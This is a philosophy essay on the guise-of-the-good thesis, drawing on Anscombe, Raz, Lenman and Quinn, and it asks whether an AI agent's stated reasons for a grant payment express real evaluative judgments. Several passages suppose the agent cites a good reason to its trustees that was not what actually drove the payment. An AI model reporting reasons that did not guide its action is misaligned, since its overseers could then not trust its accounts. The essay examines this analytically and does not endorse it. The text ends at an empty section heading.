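# Acting for reasons judged good, and whether an AI system's stated reasons are evaluative judgments

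## The thesis and the question about AI systems

The guise of the good is the thesis in the philosophy of action that an agent sees whatever it desires or intentionally does as good in some respect. On the intellectualist version, seeing something as good means believing or judging that it has some value. Philosophers developed these ideas for human beings, who can usually say why they acted. Language models, the AI systems that produce text, now also give reasons, in much the same words. Whether those words express evaluative judgments is a separate question. An evaluative judgment is an agent's belief that something is good or bad, or better or worse, in some respect, and it can guide what the agent does.

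Suppose a charity gives an AI agent a fixed budget, enough to fund either a clinic or a library in a town. The agent reads both proposals, transfers the money to the clinic, and writes to the trustees that it funded the clinic because the clinic will relieve more suffering. If a human grants officer had written that, the trustees would normally take it as a report of what the officer thought. The agent, however, may have learned from a great many letters to trustees, which very often contain such sentences, and it might produce one whatever caused the payment. Its sentence is certainly a stated evaluation, since it gives a reason for pursuing something. What would make it the agent's judgment, and not merely a likely sentence?

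### What the thesis claims

Aristotle begins the *Nicomachean Ethics* from the common opinion that every action and pursuit aims at some good. Aquinas, in the part of the *Summa Theologiae* on *The Objects of the Will*, adds that the thing willed need not be good in reality, so long as the person apprehends it as good, and the thesis has kept this qualification ever since. Kant called the thesis an old formula of the Schools. Elizabeth Anscombe brought it back into discussion in 1957, partly by asking what to make of someone who wants a saucer of mud for no purpose.

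Defenders of the thesis have never settled on one wording, but Orsi's survey *The Guise of the Good* finds several points on which they normally agree, and illustrates them with the example of going to the medicine cabinet for eye drops. To see using the drops as good is to see it as worth doing, which is more than seeing that a doctor prescribed them. "Good" here stands in for many more specific values, such as the beneficial, the agreeable, the beautiful, the morally right or the lesser evil. So the thesis does not posit a master desire for goodness behind all other desires, as psychological hedonism does with the desire for one's own pleasure. The good also need not be moral. Tenenbaum (2013), in *Guise of the Good*, points out that psychopaths and amoralists do not threaten the thesis, because they may pursue what they take to be good while caring nothing for morality. The agent with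 the budget would therefore need no theory of the good, because relief of suffering is already one of the specific values that "good" covers.

The agent may also be wrong. If Orsi picks up an irritating saline solution by mistake, using it still has a point from Orsi's perspective, which is to rest tired eyes. David Velleman, a critic of the thesis, teased its supporters for portraying the agent as "a square" who does nothing without thinking it desirable. Joseph Raz (2008), in *On the Guise of the Good*, the most careful modern defence of the intellectualist version, answers that the thesis fits Hitler and religious fanatics more straightforwardly than it fits the neighbourhood grocer. In the clinic case, whether the choice was good doesn't settle why the agent made it. The agent's sentence was false if the clinic turns out to do little for anyone, but it may still have reported a judgment.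 Even if the clinic was plainly the better choice, the agent may have paid for it without any regard to that fact.

The last point of agreement matters most for machines. Defenders of the guise of the good make a claim about what desire or intentional action is. Raz takes the claim to be a conceptual truth, though he allows exceptions. Other writers compare the thesis to "birds lay eggs", which is true although many birds lay none. A claim about what it is to act for a reason applies to anything that acts for reasons, whereas a generalisation about people, such as "most people do what they think good", would give us no information about a system with a quite different history.

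If the thesis is correct and the payment was an intentional action of the central kind, then the agent believed there was some good in funding the clinic. The thesis does not establish that the payment was such an action. Someone who takes the payment to be obviously intentional can use the thesis to infer the belief, while someone convinced that a language model has no beliefs about value can use it to infer that the model never acted intentionally. Anyone who uses the thesis to attribute the belief to the agent therefore needs separate evidence that the agent acts intentionally. Raz restricts his discussion to creatures that possess concepts, and says that the conditions under which other animals act intentionally differ radically.

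Writers also disagree about what "seeing as good" is. Raz takes it to be a belief, which the person need not have in mind at the time but which must be part of what leads to the action. Tenenbaum takes desire to be an appearance of value, which can survive disbelief, as one of two equal lines in an optical illusion still looks longer to someone who has measured them. The belief version bears more directly on the letter to the trustees, because the letter contains a judgment, and one can ask whether the agent holds that judgment without first deciding whether anything appears to a language model.

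### Intentional action and the kinds of reason

On Raz's account, a person acts intentionally when he acts because of what he believes the action to be, and that belief guides the action to its end. Knowing what one is doing is not enough, since someone who slips on ice knows that he is falling but does not fall intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three forms of intention, and the AI agent seems at first sight to exhibit each of them. It may intend to send the trustees a progress report next month, it pays the clinic with the intention of relieving suffering, and it makes the payment intentionally.

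Some intentional actions, such as doodling or scratching one's head, have no purpose and are done for no particular reason. Because of such cases, Raz, in *Reasons*, defends only the weaker claim that acting with an intention or a purpose is acting for what one takes to be a reason. Allocating a charity's budget has a purpose, so the weaker claim applies to it.

Raz compares guidance by a reason to a negative feedback mechanism. The person monitors how the action is going, mostly unconsciously, and corrects it when it strays. But guidance requires more than self-correction, which even a thermostat can do. The corrections have to serve the reason, even if that means abandoning the task. Suppose the bank rejects the transfer to the clinic, and the agent finds the right account number and tries again. The agent might only be trying to finish a payment. If the agent instead learns halfway through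 that the clinic has closed, and the relief of suffering was guiding the transfer, the agent should stop, because completing it no longer has any point.

The word "reason" has three senses that need to be distinguished. A *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of an action. An *explanatory reason* is any fact that explains why something happened, whether or not it counts in favour of anything. For example, a heat wave may be the reason a man collapsed. A *motivating reason* is the consideration for which an agent acted, as the agent saw it. Raz avoids this term because writers use it in conflicting ways, but it causes no confusion once it is defined.

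Raz's own example gives three explanations of why Jill killed Jim: she was jealous of him, a sudden rage sent the blood to her head, and she did it to inherit his wealth. All three may be true of the same act. The jealousy and the rage do not show anything that Jill saw in favour of killing him, and they are even compatible with an accident, since either might have made her lose control. The inheritance explains the killing as something she decided on, by citing a feature that she thought made it worth doing. Nobody else has to agree, and Jill herself might deny that the killing had any "value" if she uses that word only for moral value. Raz still credits her with believing that it had value, because she weighs the inheritance against other considerations, which she does not do with a rush of blood to the head. If she learns that she will never sleep again if she kills him, that will give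 her pause, whether or not she goes ahead.

Jill's belief about the money was true. When an agent's belief is false, all three kinds of reason differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates this with Othello, who kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful. Since she has been faithful, no normative reason favours the killing (leaving aside whether infidelity could ever favour murder). His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, while the explanatory reason is the fact that he believes in it.

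The payment likewise has three possible explanations: the clinic's proposal came first in the file, the agent's training had favoured medical causes, or the clinic will relieve more suffering. In its letter to the trustees, the agent gives only the last. It may well be true that the clinic will relieve more suffering, and that this counts in favour of funding it, even if the agent chose the clinic only because its proposal came first. In that case, the agent has cited a good normative reason that was not its motivating reason.

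Training can explain the payment even if the system acted for a reason. Similarly, a doctor's upbringing may explain why she cares about the sick, and she may still treat a patient for the patient's sake. But knowing that training led to the payment doesn't tell us whether it produced a system that treats suffering as a reason, or one with a habit of paying clinics and a separate habit of mentioning suffering.

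### How a language model comes to give reasons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one, often partly at random, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again. Each computation uses billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers set these numbers by having the model predict the next token across an enormous body of writing, nearly all of it by people.

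A language model can better predict what people write if it can continue a text in the writer's manner. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, hold that models learn in this way to simulate a wide range of characters, and that further training, called post-training, brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A request forms the user's part of a dialogue, and the model completes the Assistant's part. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a plain account of the same idea from the company that makes Claude, describes post-training as promoting knowledgeable and helpful responses and suppressing ineffective or harmful ones. In one common method, people compare several answers to the same request, and training then makes the kind they prefer more probable.

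An AI agent is a language model that a surrounding program has connected to tools. When the model writes a command in an agreed format, such as a search, a change to a file or a bank transfer, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Many models also write reasoning text, a passage of working before the answer or the command. The tools matter to the philosophical question. *Against Coercion* (2026), a paper on AI alignment as a social contract, observes that a language model can produce deep rational analysis in text without carrying anything out. A chatbot might compare clinics and libraries well, but it would not move any money. An agent that makes the transfer has at least done something for which "because it will relieve more suffering" could be the reason.

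An AI system's training makes it likely to offer such a reason. The system first learns from human writing, which is full of choices with justifications attached, and the relief of suffering must be one of the most common justifications for funding a clinic. It is then trained on people's comparisons of answers, and people tend to prefer answers with sensible explanations. Both stages encourage fluent and appropriate reasons, but neither requires the stated reason to be the one that produced the choice. Similarly, AI assistants often seem to express frustration when a task goes badly, although *the persona selection model* notes that they were not explicitly trained to do so.

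This weakens the letter as evidence, and an example with invented figures shows by how much. Suppose an agent guided by a judgment about suffering would write such a sentence 95 times in 100, and an agent with no such judgment would write it 90 times in 100. By Bayes' rule, reading the sentence multiplies the odds that a judgment lies behind it by 95/90, or about 1.06. Someone who was 50 per cent confident that there was a judgment should become about 51 per cent confident.

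Some writers think the mechanism already settles the question. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that probabilistic mappings learned from data fully characterise how a language model operates, that its outputs are neither owned as commitments nor guided by reasons, and that the randomness in picking tokens does not amount to choice. The point about randomness seems right. If the agent had funded the library on a second run because a different token came up, we would not call that a change of mind. The rest of the argument needs the further premise that a complete explanation at one level excludes an explanation by reasons at another. Orsi's example counts against that premise. Orsi remarks that a brain scientist might explain the trip to the medicine cabinet without mentioning reasons, and it would still be true that Orsi thought the drops a good idea. But the brain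 scientist's explanation does not show that Orsi had reasons, and we have plenty of other grounds for believing that.

*Against Coercion* takes a more generous view, on which current models arguably show some responsiveness to reasons. Its standard is deliberately weak. The agent must have a mechanism that, in at least some alternative situation, would recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and would act accordingly. The agent with the budget might pass easily, since it funds the library if told that the clinic has lost its licence. But passing shows only that the choice depends on what the proposals contain, and a simple filter that rejects unlicensed applicants would make the same switch. The intellectualist requires the agent to have taken the relief of suffering as counting in favour of the clinic, and to have funded the clinic for that reason.

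A system may have the relevant information and still fail to act on it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports experiments in which agents moved through simple grid worlds described in text. The researchers estimated the agents' beliefs from what the agents reported and from the models' internal representations, and inferred from the agents' behaviour how much value each action had for them. They concluded that some failures came from how the agents translated available information into action, not from a lack of information. The beliefs studied were about the state of the grid, not about what is good. If beliefs about value can also fail to guide action, the agent might represent the clinic as the better cause, say so truthfully, and still have paid it for some other reason.

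## Anscombe on asking why someone wants a thing

The trustees who receive the agent's letter might write back to ask why it funded the clinic. Anscombe based her account of action on that question in *Intention* (1957). She starts from the three forms of intention that the AI agent seemed to exhibit, and thinks it useless to look inward for any of them. She instead examines a public exchange in which one person asks "Why are you doing that?" and another gives a reason for acting. On her account, an action is intentional when the question "Why?", in this sense, applies to it.

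The word "why" has other senses, since one can also ask why a bridge fell or why someone expects rain. Anscombe cannot identify the sense she needs by calling it a request for a reason for acting, because she would then have to explain what a reason for acting is, and the obvious explanation mentions intentional action again. So she describes the answers that show the question does not apply.

### Answers that refuse the question

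The simplest way to reject the question "Why are you doing that?" is to answer "I did not know I was doing that." Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, gives the example of someone who sprays a lawn with grass killer, believing it is weedkiller. If a neighbour asks "Why are you spraying your lawn?", the person answers "To kill these weeds." If the neighbour asks "Why are you spraying grass killer on your lawn?", the person is alarmed and has no reason to give. Both questions describe the same action, but the person is only spraying the lawn intentionally, not spraying grass killer intentionally. An action is therefore intentional only under some of its descriptions, and the agent has to know that those descriptions are true.

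Someone can also refuse the question because the movement was involuntary. Anscombe sees that using the word "involuntary" could make her account circular again, so she relies on a small class of movements she can describe without it, such as the jerk that sometimes goes through the whole body as a person falls asleep. The person knows about the jerk without observing it, but does not know its cause in this way.

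Finally, an answer may offer only evidence or a cause. If a woman says she is going to run this evening and, when asked why, replies that she has run every Tuesday this year, she has supported a prediction but not yet given a reason for running. A man who has knocked a cup off the table may explain that he saw a face at the window and it made him jump. Anscombe calls this a mental cause. He knows what made him jump without having to investigate, just as people know their reasons, so immediate knowledge can't distinguish reasons from causes. Her discussion of revenge offers a better distinction. "Because he killed my brother" also mentions a past event, but the avenger thinks of the brother's death as bad and of his own action as doing harm in return. Anscombe therefore brings good and harm into her account well before she discusses the saucer of mud. She admits that some cases are unclear,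 such as "I put it down because he told me to", though Singh takes her to hold, more radically, that reasons are not causes at all.

Anscombe says that people who doodle or drum their fingers for no particular reason answer the question, rather than refuse it, when they say "no reason", just as "None" answers the question of how much money someone has in his pocket. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, rejects the comparison because zero is an amount of money, whereas "no reason" is not a reason. Someone who says "no reason" is correcting the questioner's assumption that there was one, much as someone who says "I didn't steal the tarts!" is correcting a person who asks why they stole them.

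The two corrections differ, though, because someone who denies stealing the tarts rejects the description of what he did, while someone who says he is drumming his fingers for no reason accepts the description and shows that he already knew he was doing it. O'Brien considers a similar reply and answers that the agent's knowledge would then mark the action as intentional, and the question would add nothing. This seems a fair criticism of the question as an independent test. O'Brien suggests that "Why?" suits adult human beings because they can weigh considerations, and so usually act only when they see something in favor of the action. If so, people who ask an AI agent "Why?" presuppose that it can weigh considerations too.

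Even so, Anscombe argues that "no particular reason" cannot be the answer every time. If nobody ever gave any other answer, there would be no such question as "Why?" and no intentional action. Sometimes the answer also makes no sense. If a man hunted out all the green books in his house, spread them carefully on the roof and said he had no particular reason, Anscombe thinks we would not understand him, even though his sentence is perfectly good English.

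### Knowing what one is doing

*Practical knowledge* is Anscombe's term for agents' knowledge of what they are intentionally doing, which does not rest on observing themselves. Frey (2017), in *Action, Knowledge, and Human Goodness*, warns against treating this lack of observation as all there is to practical knowledge. People also know without observation that the square root of 9 is 3, and the man who knocked over the cup knew without observation what had startled him. *Understanding “Practical Knowledge”* makes a similar complaint, and adds that readers have neglected Anscombe's ancient and medieval sources.

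Anscombe's own explanation uses a man with a shopping list and a detective who follows him, writing down whatever he buys. If the man's list has butter on it and he buys margarine, he has made a mistake in what he did, and changing the list would not correct it. If the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in his record. Practical knowledge is like the shopping list because the action has to match it. Anscombe borrows the medieval formula that such knowledge is the cause of what it understands. An AI agent that consulted a log of its transfers before telling the trustees what it had done would know about them only by observation, as the detective knows what the man bought.

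Frey reports that most philosophers think Anscombe asks too much of human knowledge here. People often fail to do what they intend, so it is hard to see how intending to do something could be enough to know that one is doing it. Anscombe raises this difficulty herself with the example of a man directing a building project he cannot see. If the workers ignore his orders, what he would have said about the building is false, and he did not know what was being built. But the objection concerns how far an agent's knowledge extends to what actually happens. It does not affect the contrast between the list and the record, which is more useful for telling an agent from a commentator on its behaviour.

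### From the pump handle to the point of pumping

In Anscombe's best-known example, a man is moving his arm up and down. He does it to work a pump, he works the pump to fill the water tank of a house, and he fills the tank to poison the people inside, who govern the country. Each answer to the question "Why?" describes the same action in a wider setting. *The Intention of Intention* (Millgram, 2026) compares these descriptions to nested Russian dolls. The widest description gives the intention with which the man does everything the narrower ones describe.

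The links between the descriptions depend on the agent's beliefs, which limit what he can sincerely say. A man cannot be going upstairs to fetch his camera if he agrees that it is in the cellar. Anyone who does one thing in order to bring about another must accept that "If you do that, it won't happen" is incompatible with his intention.

In section 25 Anscombe asks whether people can settle their intentions just by stating them. The man at the pump may know that the water is poisoned and say that he didn't care about that, because he was only doing his usual job. If he is telling the truth, he did not poison the household intentionally, although he knew that he was poisoning it. But for his claim to be true, pumping must really be his usual job, and he must not have done anything to help the poisoning that the job did not require. Anscombe treats his word as final only when no such checks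 remain. In later work, as Millgram notes, she criticises people who think they can turn a bribe into a gift by telling themselves that it is one. For the agent with the budget, a comparable check would be whether it had opened the parts of the proposals about suffering before it paid the clinic.

The man need not recite the whole series to himself as he pumps. In section 42 Anscombe says that practical reasoning set out in full is meant to describe an order, and would be absurd as an account of what goes on in someone's mind. Asking why the man acts brings out the same order, from the moving arm to the poisoning. So the lack of an inner recital does not count against an intention, and it seems to follow that a recital does not establish one. The same applies to a model's reasoning text, since an agent might fund the clinic to relieve suffering without having written that this was its aim.

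The series has an outer end. The man at the pump hopes that these deaths will lead to a perfect society, but he has no idea how they would do so. Millgram therefore places the perfect society outside the action, as what the man sees in it rather than something he is in the course of bringing about. Millgram also gives the example of a visitor to an amusement park who is standing in line to get a ticket, and getting a ticket to ride the roller coaster, because riding it is fun. The fun gives all of this a point, but having fun isn't a further thing the visitor does by means of riding, in the way that riding is a further thing done by means of queueing.

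### The saucer of mud

Anscombe next considers wanting, and Gosling explains in *Desirability Characterisations* that she means only wants that lead to action, not idle longings. Suppose a man says he wants a saucer of mud. When asked what for, he says he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it. A patient listener would try to find out what he sees in it. Perhaps the mud is a symbol of something, or he finds it delightful, or he would like to have something to call his own. If he rejects every suggestion and says philosophers have shown that one can want anything whatever, Anscombe thinks he is talking nonsense. Any of the suggestions would have given a *desirability characterization*, her term for a description that shows what is good about a wanted thing and so ends the question "What for?"

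Anscombe uses a deliberately repellent example to show how asking why someone wants a thing comes to an end. A Nazi who knows he is about to die chooses a spot for his mortar because it gives him a good line of fire on some Jewish children. He wants to kill them because it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews. Asking what he wants to do the befitting thing *for* would treat it as a means to something else, and he has just explained that it is not, so we already know what he is after. We can still attack his reasoning and tell him that nobody should be a Nazi, but then we are disputing his values and no longer asking what they are. Other kinds of questions also remain open. As Millgram points out, one can ask the visitor on the roller coaster what kind of fun it is and get an informative answer.

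A person who wants something has to see it as good in some way, but no particular way is required. Anscombe's phrase for this is *bonum est multiplex* ("good takes many forms"). Someone who says only "It's a good thing to have" has implied that there is a desirability characterization but has not given one. A person can also find something desirable in one respect and not pursue it. In Gosling's example, a person may think lobster both tasty and indigestible, and eat it for the taste.

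Even Milton's Satan, who says "Evil be thou my good", can say what is good about what he wants. In a passage from Anscombe that Kirwin quotes in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, Satan might answer by condemning goodness as slavish and inglorious, and the good of choosing evil would then be his liberty. Velleman objects in *The Guise of the Good* that this is "a rather sappy Satan", who still loves the good at heart. Kirwin replies that people who have spent time with someone who ruthlessly pursues his own liberty and glory would hardly call him sappy. That is true, but Velleman could accept it. He wants to allow for a Satan who opposes every form of good, and Anscombe's example doesn't show that such a character is impossible.

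Gosling raises a different objection, to Anscombe's claim about where the questions stop. A man who lives for pleasure might become convinced that only healthy food is enjoyable, and order a nut cutlet because it is healthy. Anyone who stopped asking at that point would mistake a pleasure-seeker for a hypochondriac, since he could still explain that he wants healthy food because he enjoys it. Gosling's breakfast example raises the opposite problem. A traveller searches a strange town for a restaurant because he wants breakfast, and he has never considered what is good about breakfast. If pressed, he may say that it keeps him going through the morning, but he has only just thought of that, and it isn't why he went looking. He has been working out how to get breakfast, so he isn't acting for no particular reason. And if "breakfast" itself counts as a desirability characterization, so must "lunch"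 and "tea".

The sybarite example shows only that Anscombe should make a weaker claim, that once someone has given a desirability characterization, others can understand the want without a further answer, even if there is one. The traveller is a harder case. One can call his reasoning degenerate, as Gosling suggests, but much of what people do is like looking for breakfast. Habit can apparently be the starting point for reasoning where one expected a view about what is good, and a person who has to explain the habit can come up with a respectable reason on the spot.

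In section 40 Anscombe compares the relation between wanting and good to the relation between judging and truth. Someone who judges that it is raining takes this to be true, though it may not be. Similarly, someone who wants a thing takes it to be good in some way, though it may not be. The parallel is imperfect, because an account of truth has to mention how things really are, whereas an account of wanting needs only what the person conceives as good. But a person can't make just anything count as good. Bond (1981), in *On Desiring the Desirable*, points out that Anscombe requires the good the person has in mind to really be one of the forms of good, even if the thing he wants lacks it. For example, if a man wants mud because he wrongly believes it will cure his rash, we understand him because relief from a rash is a real good. Anscombe also allows for people who are too inarticulate to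 say what is good about the things they want, but this is hardly the difficulty with a language model, which can describe almost anything as good when asked.

### Whether Anscombe held the guise of the good

Readers disagree about how much of the traditional thesis is in the book. Frey attributes all of it to Anscombe, and argues that it cannot be separated from practical knowledge. When a person knows that she is pumping in order to fill the tank, she knows an order of means and ends, and from that order she knows what is supposed to be good about moving the handle. On Frey's reading, knowing what one is doing is the same as knowing the supposed good of doing it. Millgram advises against being quick to read Anscombe as holding the old view that all action aims at the good, because this makes it easy to miss her original use of the materials. Wiseman thinks that philosophers need to completely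 rethink the character of the book. Anscombe wrote it while she was publicly opposing Oxford's decision to give Harry Truman an honorary degree, and Wiseman reads it as a product of Anscombe's ethical and political disputes.

Anscombe states the thesis about wanting directly when she writes that our concept of wanting requires that a man "see what he wants under the aspect of some good". She does not extend it to every intentional action, since she accepts that people do some things for no particular reason. Gosling therefore takes good to be, for her, the formal object of wanting *for a reason*, meaning that such wanting by its nature involves taking its object to be good. She also does not say that seeing something under the aspect of some good consists in believing that it has value. She generally resists turning a requirement on how we make sense of action into a state of the agent's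 mind, a step that the intellectualist version of the thesis needs.

Other philosophers accept the question "Why?" but deny that the answer must appeal to something the agent sees as good. Kirwin reports Kieran Setiya's view that an agent answers by giving the consideration she is acting on, and that she can do so without thinking it supports what she does. Setiya argues that people often act on bad reasons, and that putting the explanation in the first person does not change what follows from it. Kirwin urges caution about the step to the first person, because something clearly possible for people in general may be very odd as a thought about oneself. People often have false beliefs, for example, but I cannot comfortably say "I believe that it is raining, and it isn't." This blocks a quick argument for Setiya's conclusion, but doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

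### Whether the desire for mud is only strange

Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, thinks that the mud example is forceful because of its grammar. "I want a fish" means one thing in a restaurant and another on a river bank, and listeners fill in the rest because they know what people usually want to do with fish. "I want a saucer of mud" baffles them because they have no idea what people want to do with saucers of mud. If a man says instead that he wants someone to bring him a saucer of mud and place it in his hands, we know exactly what he wants, which is why we can conclude that he is weird. Lenman accuses Anscombe of confusing two kinds of intelligibility. If we can't tell what someone wants, his words are nonsense to us, but they are not nonsense if we know what he wants and just can't see why anyone would want it.

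Lenman is right about Anscombe's wording. Her example does not support her claim that the man deprives the word "want" of sense. But in the case of the green books on the roof, she had already distinguished a faulty sentence from a man we cannot understand, and the mud example works well enough if we read it the same way. We can still ask "What for?" after hearing about the saucer and the hands, because the question does not ask for a more detailed description of what the man wants.

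The philosopher Warren Quinn makes this clearer with the case of a man who wants only to turn on radios. He does not want to hear music or news, and he does not care whether the radios are tuned to a station. We know exactly what he wants, but it is hard to see how the desire gives him any reason to turn on the next radio. Quinn concludes that an account of reasons that starts from bare desires omits evaluation, the person's sense that the action is good in some way.

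Lenman answers that we shouldn't expect to find evaluation by examining one desire on its own. A creature that only ever wanted to keep eating plankton would probably never form the concept of a reason, and neither would a creature whose desires changed at random. Human beings have many desires, in stable patterns. If the man wants to hear the music because he will enjoy it, wants not to look back on a joyless life, and wants other people to like him, as they tend not to like the joyless, then his behaviour makes sense, and we have explained it using only desires. On this view, desirability characterizations are real, but they grow out of stable habits of wanting and liking, whereas Quinn and Anscombe suppose that the wanting depends on the characterizations.

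It is not clear that the pattern is what helps. Each of Lenman's additions brings in something people recognise as good, such as pleasure, a life without regret or the company of friends. We can give the man a different pattern that is just as stable and rich. He wants to turn on radios, so he wants to live near radio shops, save money for batteries and be on good terms with people who own radios. His desires support one another for years, and we still don't see what he sees in turning on radios. Lenman could reply that pleasure and friendship seem to need no explanation only because nearly everyone wants them. He may be right, and the mud and radio examples can't settle whether things are good because people want them in this way or the other way round.

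Anscombe's demand does not depend on settling it. When a person acts for a reason, and not from a habit like the traveller's, an explanation from his own point of view has to include something he sees in the action. A more exact description of the object he wants doesn't provide this. Lenman himself makes the man at the radio intelligible by mentioning the pleasure of the music. Quinn's man has told us everything about what he wants, but not why he turns on radios.

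## Raz's argument that acting for a reason involves a belief in value

Anscombe held that people who want something must see it as good in some way, but she did not say what kind of mental state this involves. Raz takes it to be a belief. He takes no position on how intentions relate to desires, and bases his argument on what it is to act intentionally and what it is for a fact to be a reason.

### Three propositions and a conclusion

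Raz starts from a provisional version of the thesis, which consists of three propositions:

1. People who act intentionally act for reasons, as they themselves see those reasons.
2. To specify the intention that makes an action intentional is to identify central features of the reasons for which the person acts.
3. A fact is a reason for an action because it establishes that the action has some value.

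He concludes that people act intentionally in, and because of, a belief that there is some good in what they are doing.

We cannot infer what people believe from a truth about what reasons are alone, because people often fail to believe what follows from their other beliefs. A cook can know that there is water in the pan without knowing that there is H2O in it. The conclusion that acting for a reason involves a belief in value therefore requires the link between reasons and value to be part of the concept of a reason, so that anyone who has the concept has at least a rough grasp of the link. Raz compares this to the case of a man who believes that his brother is a bachelor. If the man is a competent speaker, we need no further evidence to credit him with the belief that his brother is unmarried.

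A person acting for a reason need not use the word "good", or even have the general concept. It is enough that he believes the action has some specific property, such as saving a life, and recognises that property as making the action worth doing. Raz (2016), in *The Guise of the Bad*, adds that the person may be unable to put the property into words, and may even have no view about which property it is, so long as he believes there is one. He may also think the action is good simply because it is his duty. So a philosopher who rejects the thesis can still satisfy it whenever he acts.

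### From guidance to approval

Raz builds on Anscombe's observation that people know what they are intentionally doing. This knowledge is not enough to make an action intentional, as the example of the person slipping on ice showed. The agent's beliefs must also guide the action. That guidance suggests that the agent approves of the action as he believes it to be. Since value is what people approve of, the agent must think the action has some value.

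A person can approve of an action in this sense and still do it very reluctantly. He may be convinced that it is the worse of two options, or may do it to hurt himself, and Raz claims only that he sees some good in it. The approval also doesn't have to be a feeling. Fear consists partly in the belief that one is in danger, and the feeling alone would not identify it as fear. Raz thinks that intention likewise consists partly in a belief about the action.

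The weak step in Raz's argument is the move from guidance to approval. A man who strokes his hair as he reads has some grasp of what his hand is doing, and this grasp guides the hand, but it would be odd to say that he approves of the stroking. Raz offers the argument as one to accept unless something counts against it, and he then raises many of the difficulties himself.

### Independent and embedded intentions

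An *independent intention* is one a person can have while not doing what he intends. Raz intends to fly to New York next week, for example, and he still intends to finish his paper while he eats, sleeps or gossips with friends. An *embedded intention* is the intentionality in how a person carries out an action. When Raz picks up a glass and sips from it while thinking about a flaw in his argument, he drinks intentionally, but he need not have had any intention to drink apart from the drinking. Many actions involve both. For example, someone who sets out to describe a friend's holiday has an independent intention to describe it, and he says the word "went" intentionally without ever having a separate intention to say it.

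If the AI agent with the charity's budget has intentions at all, it may have independently intended to pay the clinic. It would not have needed an independent intention to write each digit of the account number, just as a speaker doesn't need one to say the word "went" in a sentence. We can therefore ask whether the agent believed in the value of its action without looking for a belief about each digit.

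Some intentional actions seem to involve no belief in a reason for them. Raz describes a man called Ignatius, who puts a bomb on a passenger flight to destroy incriminating documents and is certain that everyone on board will die. Raz thinks that Ignatius kills the passengers intentionally, yet Ignatius may see no reason to kill them. Their deaths do not help to destroy the documents, and he would be just as happy if the plane were empty. Raz denies that Ignatius has a reason to kill them just because killing them comes with destroying the documents, since a reason to do one thing does not generate reasons for everything else one does by doing it. Instead, Raz argues that the embedded intention to kill derives from the intention to destroy the documents. Ignatius knows that by doing what he sees reason to do he will also be killing people, and his intention to kill consists in nothing more.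 Raz therefore amends the claim that people act intentionally for reasons. The agent must believe that there is a reason either for the action itself or for another action by which he knows he will be performing it.

The amendment deals with Ignatius but not with idle acts, such as running your fingers through your hair or scratching at a table top while you talk. People could do these things with an independent intention, but normally they don't. Raz concludes that people do them for no reason, after considering the alternative that their reasons are too trivial to mention.

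Raz therefore restricts the thesis to people who act *with an independent intention*. These people act for reasons, as they themselves see those reasons. The propositions about specifying the intention and about reasons and value are unchanged, except that "intention" now means independent intention. It follows that people who act with an independent intention believe that what they are doing has some value, unless they are ignorant or confused about the concepts involved.

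Raz defines independent intentions by when a person can have them, without mentioning reasons or value, so restricting the thesis to them doesn't rule out counterexamples by definition. The revised thesis would be false if people commonly planned to do things in which they saw no value. The restriction also fits Anscombe's examples. She accepted "no particular reason" from someone drumming his fingers, but not from the man with the green books, whose project takes some planning.

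Raz himself raises a more serious worry, which is that the original argument was supposed to explain what intentional action is, yet he has now admitted intentional actions that it doesn't cover. He answers that actions can be more or less fully intentional, and that the facts that put idle acts outside the thesis also make them less fully intentional. The man stroking his hair, for example, is attending to something else. If his fingers slip and he starts to flatten his hair, he may not notice and would not mind. Raz deals with kleptomania in a similar way. But he goes too far when he adds that nobody can attend to turning on a tap without believing that there is a point to it. Quinn's man presumably attends to the radios he turns on, and the dispute is over whether he sees any point in turning them on.

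In 2016 Raz wrote that his view of human action holds because human beings can come to recognise the value of things, and those who have this power use it automatically unless sleep, drugs or the like disable it. He does not derive the view from the nature of intention or choice, since some animals, and some human beings, act intentionally without being able to judge anything valuable. So even firm evidence that an AI agent had intended a payment in advance would not show that it believed the payment was good without further evidence that it could recognise value.

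### Deciding and weighing

Raz has restricted the thesis, but he still has to show that people see their reasons as showing some good in what they do. He begins with decisions. Someone who acts for a purpose sees something in his situation that makes the action seem worthwhile. If he could mention only a psychological condition that pushed him to act, he would be reporting something he had observed in himself.

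Taking an action to be worthwhile involves being ready to weigh its good and bad features. If the person had known of something bad about the action, he would have judged whether the features he was acting for were important enough, relative to the bad one, to still make it the thing to do. Raz notes that the person might still act for what he took to be the lesser reason, so his final choice does not show whether he weighed anything. Jill's inheritance passes this test, unlike the rush of blood to her head.

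Setiya, whom Raz regards as the leading recent challenger of the thesis, thinks it is enough that people can explain what they are doing and why. Raz agrees that everyone who acts intentionally believes in some explanation of the action, and that this explanation need not incline anyone to think the action justified. But he objects that Setiya cannot distinguish Jill's jealousy from the inheritance, because Jill could know that both explain the killing, though only the inheritance explains why she did not resist the pull to kill.

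In *Goodness and Desire*, Boyle and Lavin (2010) trace such disagreements to a deeper one about explanation. Most philosophers of action now suppose that we explain an action by citing an earlier psychological state that caused it. A desire could presumably cause behaviour whether or not the person thought its object good. Boyle and Lavin quote Setiya's remark that an agent who acts on a reason takes it as *his* reason, but need not take it to be a good one. They instead defend an Aristotelian view, on which explaining an action by the agent's reasons means showing what good drew him towards it.

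Setiya can answer the point about Jill by saying that taking something as one's reason is a special psychological state, which a person may lack towards her own jealousy. Orsi's survey, *The Guise of the Good*, reports that Setiya describes this state as a desire-like belief that agents have about themselves. But the state would also have to lead people to weigh the reason against bad features of the action, and it is hard to describe that weighing without saying that the person judges some things to matter more than others.

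### Ben's jump

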